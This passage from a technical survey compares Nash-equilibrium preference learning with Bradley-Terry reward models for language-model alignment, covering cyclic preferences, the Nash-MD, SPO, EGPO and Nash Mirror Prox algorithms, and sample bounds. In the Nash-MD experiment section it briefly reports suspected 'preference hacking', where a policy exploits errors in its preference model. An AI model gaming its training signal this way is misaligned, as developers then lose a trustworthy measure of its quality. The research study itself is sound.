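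Munos and colleagues conclude that maximising a score can conflict with any reasonable notion of optimising preferences, even when Bradley-Terry holds. Their example supports a weaker conclusion. The winning margin is half a percentage point, and the constraint is artificial, although they note that a heavy KL penalty on the split between $y_1$ and $y_2$ would have a similar effect. More importantly, the reward model in the example is perfect, so a developer could convert its scores into win probabilities and use those to find $y_3$, without ever fitting a function of two responses. The example therefore supports changing the training target. Whether the new target is better depends on what a score gap measures. The mixture is better for people on average if they benefit more from an answer that scores much higher, but $y_3$ is better if all that matters is which answer they would choose.

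### Diversity

The next argument concerns what a policy should do when people disagree. Munos and colleagues imagine three types of people, each of whom cares about only one pair of responses and chooses at random when shown any other pair. Type 1 always picks $y_2$ over $y_1$, type 2 always picks $y_1$ over $y_3$, and type 3 always picks $y_3$ over $y_2$. Type 1 is slightly less common, making up $\tfrac13 - \varepsilon$ of the population, while the other two types each make up $\tfrac13 + \varepsilon/2$.

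With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the shares are 23.3%, 38.3% and 38.3%. People who do not care about a pair split evenly, so the population prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ 61.7% of the time, $y_1$ to $y_3$ 69.2% of the time and $y_3$ to $y_2$ 69.2% of the time, which forms a cycle. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons scores $y_1$ at about 0.1, $y_3$ at 0 and $y_2$ at −0.1, and is wrong by 17 percentage points on every pair. A policy that maximises this score without a penalty always gives $y_1$, although most people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$.

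The Nash policy can be worked out by hand. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities that it gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and measure each winning margin as the distance above 50%. Against a rival that always gives $y_1$, the policy gains whenever it gives $y_2$ and loses whenever it gives $y_3$. These must balance, because in a cycle of three the Nash policy exactly ties with each response:

$$b \times 0.117 = c \times 0.192.$$

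The same condition for a rival that always gives $y_2$ is $c \times 0.192 = a \times 0.117$. The two conditions together give $a : b : c = 0.192 : 0.192 : 0.117$, so each response's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two.

| Response | Share of people who favour it | Margin between the other two | Weight in Nash policy | Weight when maximising score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
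| $y_1$ | 38.3% | 19.2 points | 38.3% | 100% |
| $y_2$ | 23.3% | 19.2 points | 38.3% | 0% |
| $y_3$ | 38.3% | 11.7 points | 23.3% | 0% |

Munos and colleagues think the near-even mixture better matches the diversity of human preferences, since each type favours one of the three responses. They also value its stability. If $\varepsilon$ moves from just above zero to just below, the score-maximising policy switches from always giving $y_1$ to always giving $y_2$, while the Nash policy barely changes.

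However, the weights are not proportional to how many people favour each response. More people favour $y_3$ than $y_2$, yet the Nash policy gives $y_2$ more often. If type 1 becomes even rarer, $y_2$, the response it favours, gains weight. This is because the policy must give $y_2$ often enough to avoid losing to a policy that always gives $y_1$, and it must do so more often when fewer people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$. The mixture protects the policy from being beaten by another policy, and any resemblance to proportional representation is a by-product.

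The comparison also leaves out the KL penalty, which makes a reward-based policy spread its answers too. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the fitted scores give a policy that chooses $y_1$ 67% of the time, $y_3$ 24% and $y_2$ 9%. That policy changes gradually with $\varepsilon$. It still favours $y_1$, because $y_1$ has the highest fitted score.

Swamy and colleagues state the contrast as a theorem, using preferences over three responses for which the only Nash policy gives two responses equally often and the third less often, but still sometimes. They argue that reward-based methods starting from an even reference policy can only end with one response, an even split between two, or an even split among all three. This holds when the policy maximises the reward with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With such a penalty, the formula behind direct preference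 optimisation implies that any policy which gives every response some probability is optimal for some reward, namely $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. A reward that leads to the Nash policy therefore exists, but fitting a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons does not generally find it.

An experiment by Swamy and colleagues shows the failure in a small case. They combined three groups in varying proportions. Each group had consistent preferences over three options, but the overall preferences were cyclic. Their algorithm, which rewards a response for beating the policy's other responses, learned the Nash policy almost exactly. The reward-based alternative typically settled on a single option, far from the Nash policy, even though they kept updating its reward model with new comparisons throughout training. The result confirms the theory, but it is weak evidence of how a large language model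 would behave, because choosing among three options doesn't involve generalising over language.

A Nash policy does not always produce varied answers either. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a penalty, it gives a single response exactly when one response beats each of the others. Cycles among the other responses make no difference. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, and 53%, 52% and 51% of people prefer a fourth response to the first, second and third respectively. The Nash policy always gives the fourth, although nearly half the population prefers the other response in each comparison. Even when the policy mixes responses, it may omit one. In another example, four responses form a cycle. The Nash policy gives three of them a third of the time each and never gives the fourth, although two-thirds of people prefer the fourth to one of the three.

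Changing how the game rewards a win does not fully solve this. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth function of the preference probabilities can guarantee an equilibrium that exactly matches a target policy reflecting the spread of human preferences, even when Bradley-Terry holds. The argument from diversity therefore applies where no response beats all the others, and even there the resulting mixture of responses may not be fair.

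### Dependence on the sampled pairs

The remaining argument is about what a reward model's scores mean when Bradley-Terry is wrong. Liu and colleagues give an example that illustrates the problem, though they use it for another purpose. Five people rank three responses. Two rank $y_1$ first, then $y_2$, then $y_3$, and the other three rank $y_3$ first, then $y_1$, then $y_2$. The majority preferences contain no cycle, and $y_3$ beats each of the others by three votes to two.

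Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. The best Bradley-Terry fit puts $y_1$ about 0.3 above $y_3$, because all five people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, which raises $y_1$'s score. Now suppose the policy supplying the responses has learned to avoid $y_2$, so that it gives $y_1$ and $y_3$ each four times as often as $y_2$. Comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_3$ become four times as common as those between any other pair of different responses. Refitting on this data puts $y_3$ about 0.19 above $y_1$, so the best response changes even though nobody's preferences have changed. The switch occurs when $y_2$ becomes half as common as each of the others.

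Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the data, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular response. If the model gets some pair's win rate wrong, making one member of that pair more common changes the averages in a way that the old scores cannot match, so the scores have to change. Munos and colleagues conclude that whenever Bradley-Terry fails to fit, some other distribution over the same responses will produce different score gaps.

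*Attention Limited Reward Learning* describes the effect more precisely for preferences that are all close to 50%. The fitted score gaps are then the weighted least-squares approximation to the true log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The fit can misrank responses even when the weights are equal. In the paper's example, the three pairs are equally common, but the fit ranks the second-best response first.

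A preference model with unlimited data and capacity does not have this problem. It estimates the probability for each pair separately, and the proportion of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$ does not depend on how often the two are compared. Munos and colleagues see a practical benefit for training in rounds, where the policy changes and developers collect new comparisons on its latest responses. They expect a reward model to need complete retraining after each round, whereas developers could extend a preference model with the new data.

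If Bradley-Terry holds exactly, this advantage disappears. The true score gaps then match every pair, so they also match every weighted average of pairs. Changing the mix of sampled pairs therefore affects how quickly the estimates become accurate, but not the values they approach.

In practice, preference models also depend more on their data than they would in the ideal case. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data or an imperfect network, the model's accuracy on a pair depends on how much similar data it was trained on. Ye and colleagues give this as a main reason for the KL penalty in their version of the game, because a preference model trained on the reference policy's responses is accurate only near those responses and often performs poorly elsewhere. A preference model therefore mostly risks being wrong about pairs unlike those in its data, whereas a misspecified reward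 model's prediction can change even for a pair that appears many times in its data.

The dependence can even be useful. The fitted scores reproduce average win rates against the sampled responses, and a higher score always means a higher average, so the scores rank those responses by how well they do against the policy that produced them. A developer who refits the reward model on the current policy's responses therefore gets the same ranking as one who averages a preference model's predictions over opponents drawn from that policy. Swamy and colleagues suggest on similar grounds that reward-based training with fresh comparisons and sufficiently frequent updates might reach a Nash policy on average, though their own reward-based runs did not. The sampling argument is strongest against a reward model that a developer fits once and keeps using as the policy moves away from the data.

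### When the two targets coincide

If there is a true reward and no penalty, both targets select the highest-scoring response. Liu and colleagues prove this for Bradley-Terry preferences without ties, and Swamy and colleagues note that it holds whenever a reward function explains the preferences.

This result holds only if the policy can choose any response and the fitted score ranks the right response first. Two earlier examples each break one of these conditions. The rule that $y_1$ must appear twice as often as $y_2$ restricts the policy, so the targets could differ. In the five-voter example, there is no cycle, so some score ranks the responses correctly, and the Nash policy always gives $y_3$. But the Bradley-Terry score fitted to equal numbers of comparisons ranks $y_1$ first, so the reward-maximising policy chooses $y_1$.

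A KL penalty makes the targets differ even when neither problem arises. Take the same three responses, with scores 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, an unrestricted policy, a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, and $\beta = 1$. The reward-based optimum gives them 8%, 75% and 17% of the time, while the penalised Nash policy gives them 27%, 42% and 31% of the time. A policy that always answered $y_2$ would beat the Nash policy 71% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward-based policy gives $y_2$ almost always, and the Nash policy gives it 94% of the time.

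Most of this difference comes from scale. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, while score gaps have no upper limit, so the same $\beta$ restrains the Nash policy more. Raising the reward-based penalty to $\beta = 5$ produces 27%, 42% and 31%, the same as the Nash policy to the nearest percentage point. Comparing the two methods at equal $\beta$ would therefore mostly measure the difference in penalty strength.

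The Nash policy and the reward-based policy still differ when some preferences are much stronger than others, because no single adjustment of $\beta$ makes them match on every prompt. Suppose one prompt has two responses whose scores differ by 1, another has two whose scores differ by 10, and the reference policy is equally likely to give either response to each prompt. With $\beta = 1$, the Nash policy gives the better response 56% of the time for the first prompt and 62% for the second. A reward-based policy with its penalty adjusted to match on the first prompt gives the better response 91% of the time on the second.

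The log-odds payoff that Ye and colleagues describe removes the difference altogether. Under Bradley-Terry it turns the penalised contest into

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big) - \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big).$$

Neither player can affect the opponent's bracket, so each maximises its own. In the example with $\beta = 1$, both players would choose 8%, 75% and 17%.

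The log-odds game remains well defined when preferences are cyclic, so it extends standard RLHF to cases that a score cannot represent. This makes the usual payoff, the plain probability, seem less like the only choice. Ye and colleagues write that they use it mostly for historical reasons, and Shi and colleagues object that Munos and colleagues never demonstrated its advantages. *Preference learning made easy* (2025), which analyses training methods by the win rates they optimise, finds no obvious reason to consider only this payoff or to treat alignment as a zero-sum game.

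In some cases the choice of payoff hardly matters. Shi and colleagues prove that if one response beats all the others, the unpenalised game selects it under any payoff that values every losing probability less than a tie and every winning probability at least as much as a tie. A learned preference model can therefore misjudge every percentage and still lead to the right response, as long as it gets each majority right. Sun and colleagues make a similar claim for scores, that the right order is enough. In the population with three types, where no response beats the rest, switching the payoff to log-odds changes the Nash weights only from 38.3%, 38.3% and 23.3% to 38.6%, 38.6% and 22.7%.

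The payoffs behave differently when preferences are close to unanimous. Moving from 90% agreement to 99% adds 0.09 to the plain payoff but 2.4 to the log-odds, and complete agreement makes the log-odds infinite. All five voters in the earlier example prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, so a log-odds game could not use their votes without a limit on how much one comparison can count.

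## Computing a policy that no rival beats

The formula for the penalised Nash policy depends on the policy's own win rates, so finding the policy takes repeated updates. The algorithms below assume that a developer can query a preference function during training. The policy generates responses, a preference model or a person compares them, and each update shifts the policy towards the winners. The main design choice is which opponent to train the policy against.

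### Why self-play goes in circles

The obvious opponent is the policy itself. In self-play, a standard update called exponential weights multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate against the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Take the earlier cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, and the Nash policy mixes all three equally. Start from a policy that gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each. Against this policy C wins 54% of the time, A 50% and B 46%. With a deliberately large step of $\eta = 6$, the first two updates give:

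| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| After one update | 49.2% | 19.2% | 31.6% |
| After two updates | 42.5% | 15.7% | 41.8% |

C gains because A is common. Once C is common, B starts to gain, and after nine updates B has a 76% share. A then recovers and the cycle continues.

The policy also drifts outwards as it circles. Its divergence from the even mixture rises from 0.057 to 0.072 and then 0.094, and in this game it rises at every update unless the policy is already at the equilibrium. The increase equals the logarithm of the total weight before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. That total is the average of $\exp(\eta \times \text{margin})$ over the policy's own responses, where a response's margin is its win rate minus one half. A policy ties with itself, so its average margin is zero. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, the total is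 then above 1 and its logarithm is positive. Smaller steps slow the drift but do not reverse it.

The average of all the policies produced during training can still approach the Nash policy if the steps are small enough, because periods that favour A, B and C offset one another. Game theorists call this average-iterate convergence. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that to use this average for a language model, a developer would have to store and run all the past policies. Last-iterate convergence, where the final policy itself approaches the Nash policy, avoids this.

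### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues obtain last-iterate convergence by changing the opponent. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods that improve an objective while limiting how far each step moves. Every update begins by mixing the current policy with the reference policy:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}.$$

This is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities. It moves each log-probability a fraction $\eta\beta$ of the way towards the reference policy, up to a constant. The policy then takes an exponential-weights step from the mixture, with win rates measured against the mixture:

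$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\mathcal{P}(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

Ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game starts its step from the same mixture but keeps the current policy as the opponent. The three-response cycle shows how much each change helps. With an even reference policy, $\eta = 6$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the mixture moves 30% of the way to the reference, and the divergence from the Nash policy develops as follows:

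| Update rule | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without a penalty | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.094 |
| Ordinary mirror descent with the penalty | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| Nash-MD | 0.057 | 0.036 | 0.023 |

In general, Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) + 2\eta^2,$$

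where $\pi^*$ is the penalised Nash policy. The first term shrinks because of the pull towards the reference policy. The second is the error from taking a step of finite size. Competing against the mixture adds nothing further to the bound, because $\pi^*$ at least ties with every opponent in the penalised game. If the step size stays constant, the bound stops improving at $2\eta/\beta$. Shrinking the step as $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$ removes this floor and gives, after $T$ updates,

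$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

In the paper's notation, where $\tau$ is the penalty weight, the bound is $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. It does not depend on the number of possible responses or on the smallest probability the reference policy assigns to any of them. Munos and colleagues contrast it with a last-iterate guarantee for ordinary mirror descent, which weakens as that smallest probability falls. A language model gives most possible texts a tiny probability, so avoiding this dependence is an advantage.

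The bound is loose at practical settings. With $\beta = 0.008$, the weight used in the paper's experiments, the bound is 12.5 after 10,000 updates and falls below 0.1 only after 1.25 million. The theorem also assumes that each update uses exact win rates and can set the probability of every response separately.

### Applying Nash-MD to a language model

The policy-gradient version, Nash-MD-PG, replaces the exact update with sampling. For each prompt, the policy writes a response $y$, the mixture writes an opposing response $y'$, and the preference model compares them. The policy's parameters then move in the direction

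$$\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\left(\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

The update therefore makes $y$ more likely if its chance of winning exceeds one half by more than the penalty. Subtracting one half reduces the update's random variation without changing its average direction. A developer could replace the preference model's probability with one person's choice. This avoids errors in the preference model but requires new human judgements throughout training.

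Nash-MD-PG departs from the theory in two ways. It takes one gradient step, whereas the theorem assumes a complete optimisation against a fixed mixture. It also samples the opponent's response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, averaging the two models' scores for the next token. The result differs from a geometric mixture over whole responses because the rescaling at each token depends on the text so far. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

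The weight on the reference policy in the mixture becomes a separate setting. At 0 the algorithm is plain self-play, and at 1 the opponent is always the starting model, so the policy learns a best response to it. A second algorithm, Nash-EMA-PG, uses an opponent whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters. This takes less computation than averaging the policies, but can give a different result because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters.

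Munos and colleagues tested these algorithms on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters and a reward model of the same size on 92,820 human comparisons, then trained each policy for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model from Google, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. The Nash-MD-PG policies had these win rates against the policy trained on the reward model:

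| Weight on the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against the reward-trained policy |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (best response to the starting model) | 14.8% |

The policy trained with a weight of 0.125 also beat every other policy in the test. Its narrowest win was 53.0%, against the policy trained with a weight of 0.375. The moving-average policies won between 32% and 51% of their contests with the reward-trained policy.

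The best-response policy was trained only to beat the starting model, but it did so less often than the reward-trained policy (94.3% versus 99.0% of comparisons, as judged by PaLM 2). Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which the policy exploits errors that the preference model makes when comparing responses with those of one fixed opponent. The starting model was also easy to beat, and a win rate against a weak opponent can hide large differences between policies.

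Mixing does better than pure self-play, which agrees with the theory, but the exact ranking of weights is less certain. The win rate falls by 8 percentage points between weights of 0.125 and 0.25 and then rises again, even though sampling error is at most 2.3 points either way. Differences between training runs may explain some of this variation.

Munos and colleagues do not treat these results as a fair comparison of Nash and reward-based training, because the underlying models differed. They also did not tune each Nash method separately. The penalty weights, 0.05 for the reward-based policy and 0.008 for the Nash policies, are not directly comparable.

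### Self-play with a guarantee for the average

Swamy and colleagues keep the policy as its own opponent and accept a guarantee that covers only the average policy. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), simplifies an older approach in which two learners compete. Training two large models against each other takes twice the memory and is often unstable. SPO needs only one learner because preferences are antisymmetric.

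Suppose both learners start with the same policy and use the same deterministic update rule, and each gains whenever its responses beat the other's. Because their policies are identical, a given response has the same win rate for either learner, so both make the same update. Their policies therefore stay identical in every round, and the second learner can be dropped because it is a copy. The proof extends to update rules that involve chance.

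The guarantee uses regret, the amount by which the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, would have outperformed the learner's sequence of policies. Swamy and colleagues score each contest by its margin, the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so a tie counts as 0. The learner's total is 0 because each policy ties with itself. The regret after $T$ rounds, $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$, is then the largest total margin that any fixed rival could have had against the sequence. That total is $T$ times the rival's margin over the average policy, so no rival beats the average policy by more than $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$. The paper's bound is $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ because it adds the possible gains of both players.

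The average policy of any update rule whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ therefore approaches a Nash policy. For exponential weights with $n$ responses, the regret is at most $4\sqrt{T \log n}$. With three responses, about 7,000 rounds are enough that no rival beats the average policy more than 52.5% of the time. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

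Convergence is faster when one policy beats every other by more than some margin and none of the others beats another by a wider margin. The error then falls roughly in proportion to $1/T$. In theory, therefore, a developer who uses SPO when an ordinary reward would have worked need not accept slow convergence.

In practice, SPO turns preferences into rewards for standard reinforcement learning. It keeps a queue of the policy's recent attempts, typically 10 to 100, and rewards each new attempt with its win rate against them. The queue does not work with prompts, because responses to different prompts are not comparable. Instead, the policy must write at least two responses to each prompt, and each response's reward is its win rate against the others. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that this extra sampling is a computational disadvantage compared with a reward model, which can score a single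 response. The practical algorithm also returns whichever policy did best on validation data, a choice the theorem does not cover.

### Control experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models, and used computed rules to supply the preferences. In one test, the three-option cycle described earlier, SPO found the Nash policy and the reward-based method usually did not. The reward-based method kept updating its reward model throughout training in every test.

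The three-option results are averages over 50 million training steps, so they support the guarantee about the average policy but provide little evidence about the final one. In a second cyclic test, a simulated four-legged robot moved across a plane. The rule preferred positions one eighth of a turn further round the centre and, within each direction, positions further out. The Nash policy should choose all directions equally often. The trained robot favoured one direction at a time, and that direction kept shifting round the circle as training continued, so only the robot's average behaviour over training resembled the Nash policy.

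SPO matched or beat the reward-based method even when a true reward determined the preferences, a setting that favours a reward model. It also used fewer comparisons, 1 million against 2.5 million, though Swamy and colleagues had not tuned either method to reduce that number.

When Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the preferences at random, SPO performed about as well as the reward-based method on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages over many noisy comparisons, whereas SPO used each one directly. They suggest that learning a preference model might close the gap, but they did not try it. The result therefore shows a benefit of fitting a model to noisy judgements, but that model need not give each response a single score.

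The last test used preferences that depended on the whole episode. The robot had to collect as much reward as possible, but no more than a set amount in the final quarter. SPO learned to collect most of its reward early, while the reward-based method often failed to. That method's reward model could not represent the rule because it scored each moment separately and added up the scores, but a model that gave the whole episode one score could have. Reward models for language usually read the complete response, so SPO's advantage in this test may not carry over to language.

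### Reaching the equilibrium without a penalty

Nash-MD's final policy approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, but Wang and colleagues object that this equilibrium may not reflect people's actual preferences. Their method, Magnetic Preference Optimization, solves a series of games, each with a penalty that pulls the policy towards a fixed policy called the magnet. Once training has nearly solved one game, the resulting policy becomes the magnet for the next. Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence of solutions converges, and that each solution is closer than the last to the equilibrium of the game without a penalty, unless the last had already reached it.

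Suppose response A is preferred to response B 73% of the time, and the first magnet gives each response a probability of 50%. With $\beta = 1$, the solution to the first penalised game gives A a probability of 56%. Each game adds 0.23 to the log-odds of A, so A's probability reaches 91% after ten games and 99% after twenty.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the preference function. If it matches people's true preferences, removing the penalty's influence brings the policy closer to what people want. If it is a learned model, it may be accurate only near the reference policy, which was Ye and colleagues' main reason for including a penalty. Moving the magnet repeatedly allows the policy to leave that region.

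Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, avoid the series of games. They analyse optimistic multiplicative weights, a version of exponential weights that uses the latest change in win rates to anticipate the next. After an initial phase, the final policy approaches an equilibrium of the original game at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor at each update. Their proof, unlike earlier ones, allows several equilibria, but at least one must give every response a positive probability. A single nonsensical response that loses to all the others violates this condition, so the theorem does not describe a language model choosing among all possible texts.

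### Looking ahead before each update

Extragradient methods speed up convergence by making a trial update before each real one. The algorithm measures win rates against the trial policy, then returns to the original policy and uses those win rates to make the real update. In the three-response cycle, this stops the outward drift even without a penalty. From the same start and with the same step size, the divergence falls from 0.057 to 0.045 and then 0.034, but each update requires measuring win rates twice.

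*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) proves that this method converges to the penalised equilibrium at a linear rate, and that noise in the win rates adds a fixed error but does not slow convergence. However, the largest step size the proof allows shrinks as the number of possible responses grows. With 1,000 responses and $\beta = 0.1$, the main error term takes about 14,000 updates to halve at the guaranteed rate, and a language model can produce far more than 1,000 responses.

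*Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) introduces Nash Mirror Prox, whose guaranteed rate does not depend on the number of responses. This method also computes an improved opponent and then updates the policy against it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bound on the divergence halves about every four updates. Ignoring constant factors, it reaches 0.01 in about 40 updates, compared with 80,000 for Nash-MD's bound. The number of queries needed to find a policy close to the equilibrium of the original game grows with the inverse of the permitted error, rather than the inverse square as for SPO.

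These rates again assume exact win rates. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) studies learners that see only single noisy outcomes. At its rate, halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds, compared with about 256 times as many in an earlier result for simple games. Tiapkin and colleagues give a guarantee for policies with shared parameters, but across many prompts the number of samples can grow with the fourth power of the accuracy required. The fast rates therefore describe the underlying game better than they predict the amount of training needed on sampled text.

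A Nash policy is also easier to find when preferences are closer to those a score would produce. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives a mirror descent method whose final policy converges faster when the payoffs are closer to additive, that is, to a sum of separate terms for the two responses. If the payoffs are exactly additive, as log-odds are under Bradley-Terry, the opponent's policy does not affect the best reply, and one exact step solves the penalised game.

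### Tests of the later methods on language models

Zhou and colleagues trained Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B on safety-related prompts. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on human comparisons, supplied the preferences for both training and the final evaluation. They kept the two best versions from each method. The EGPO versions beat the reference policy about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD and 70–72% for Magnetic Preference Optimization. In direct contests, the EGPO versions won 53–56% of the time against Nash-MD and 51–53% against Magnetic Preference Optimization.

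Implementation made a larger difference than the choice between these algorithms. Zhou and colleagues' version of Nash-MD minimises the squared error between the policy's log-probability ratios and those the update rule requires. It beat the policy-gradient version, Nash-MD-PG, about 70% of the time. Contrastive methods such as direct Nash optimisation, SPPO and INPO also replace policy gradients with losses on pairs of responses.

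Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of their language-model test because they estimated that the available implementations would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. For Nash-MD, the main bottleneck was sampling from the geometric mixture. Their practical method, Nash Prox, doesn't use this mixture. It steadies training by adding a second penalty for moving away from a slowly updated copy of the policy, instead of taking an explicit look-ahead step.

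They trained Gemma-3-4B with a 2-billion-parameter model as the judge and evaluated the results with a separate 27-billion-parameter model. Nash Prox won 56.3% of contests against online IPO, a simpler method for the same game, and 53.4% against online DPO, which assumes Bradley-Terry. Online DPO had failed to converge in a simulated game whose preferences no score could represent, but on ordinary prompts it won 52.8% of contests against online IPO, which, like Nash Prox, is designed for general preferences.

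## Learning from limited data and training at scale

The algorithms described so far query an existing preference function, but in practice a developer starts with a finite set of labelled comparisons. The overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to fit a preference model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and then search for that model's Nash policy. This works only if the fitted model is accurate on the responses that the search reaches. Ye and colleagues worked out how many labels this accuracy requires. Later researchers dropped most of this theory and trained language models with losses similar to the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss.

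### Learning from a fixed dataset

When a developer has a fixed set of comparisons, many preference functions will fit them about equally well but disagree about responses that are rare in the data. A policy trained against only the best-fitting function may achieve a high win rate by exploiting that function's errors on those responses.

Ye and colleagues guard against this by planning for the worst plausible function. Their algorithm starts from $M$ candidate functions and finds the one that fits best, $\hat P$. It then keeps every candidate $P$ whose predictions on the dataset are close to those of $\hat P$:

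$$\sum_{i=1}^n \big(P(x_i,y_i,y_i') - \hat P(x_i,y_i,y_i')\big)^2 \le \log\frac{M}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. Finally, it chooses the policy with the highest penalised win rate when both the opponent and the preference function are as unfavourable as possible. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this approach pessimism.

If the true preference function is among the candidates, the policy's result against its worst opponent falls short of the Nash policy's by at most

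$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(M/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how well the dataset covers contests between the Nash policy and its possible opponents. It is the largest value of a ratio, taken over all candidate functions and opponents. The numerator is the squared difference between the candidate's and $\hat P$'s values for the Nash policy's win rate against the opponent. The denominator is the average squared difference between the two functions on the dataset. When $C$ is small, functions that agree on the data must also roughly agree about the Nash policy's win rates.

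With 24 million candidates, a 5% chance of failure, 100,000 comparisons and $C = 1$, the bound is 0.08. Raising $C$ to 100 raises the bound to 0.8, which guarantees nothing, because a win rate can't be more than 0.5 below one half. It would then take 10 million comparisons to bring the bound back to 0.08.

Ye and colleagues doubt that $C$ is small for language models. Small differences in the probability of each token multiply over a long response, so two models can give the same text very different probabilities. They considered using Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to generate training data for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On 15,000 prompts, the average KL divergence between the two was 456.4, so a typical response from one model is about $10^{198}$ times less likely under the other. They conclude that a developer is unlikely to learn the best policy from a fixed dataset.

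This evidence is indirect because $C$ compares the predictions of preference functions, not the probabilities of texts. If people judge answers mostly by features such as accuracy and tone, functions that agree on those features in the dataset may also agree on responses that would almost never appear there. The divergence shows that the two models' outputs overlap too little to rely on, but generalisation is still possible.

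### Collecting comparisons in rounds

The alternative is to collect new comparisons during training. In each round of Ye and colleagues' online algorithm, a main agent adopts the Nash policy for the preference function that best fits all the data so far. To explore, the algorithm also chooses a second policy, the "enhancer", whose comparison with the main agent is most uncertain, meaning that plausible preference functions differ far more on this comparison than on the earlier data. Both policies answer a new batch of prompts, an annotator compares their answers, and the next round begins with the enlarged dataset.

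The guarantee for this algorithm does not require good coverage at the start. It depends instead on the eluder coefficient, $d$, which limits how often new data can surprise a learner who has fitted everything seen before. After about $T = 2d$ rounds, at least one main agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the Nash policy's result, provided that each round supplies

$$\frac{18\,T\log(2TM/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

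comparisons. With the same $M$ and $\delta$ as before, $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this means 20 rounds of about 850,000 comparisons, or 17 million in total. The developer also needs validation data to find out which round produced the good policy.

Neither policy can be computed exactly for a language model. Ye and colleagues approximate the enhancer by sampling four responses from the main agent and taking the winner of a knockout tournament. The resulting policy stays close to the main agent, with a divergence of at most $\log 4 - \tfrac34 \approx 0.64$ if a score ranks the four responses. They train the main agent with a self-play version of identity preference optimisation.

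### Identity preference optimisation

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy directly on labelled pairs, as DPO does, but does not assume Bradley-Terry. Its aim is to maximise the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent $\mu$, minus the KL penalty. As with a reward, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential factor, here $\exp(\mathcal{P}(y \succ \mu)/\beta)$. Write $h$ for the difference between two responses' log-ratios:

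$$h(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}.$$

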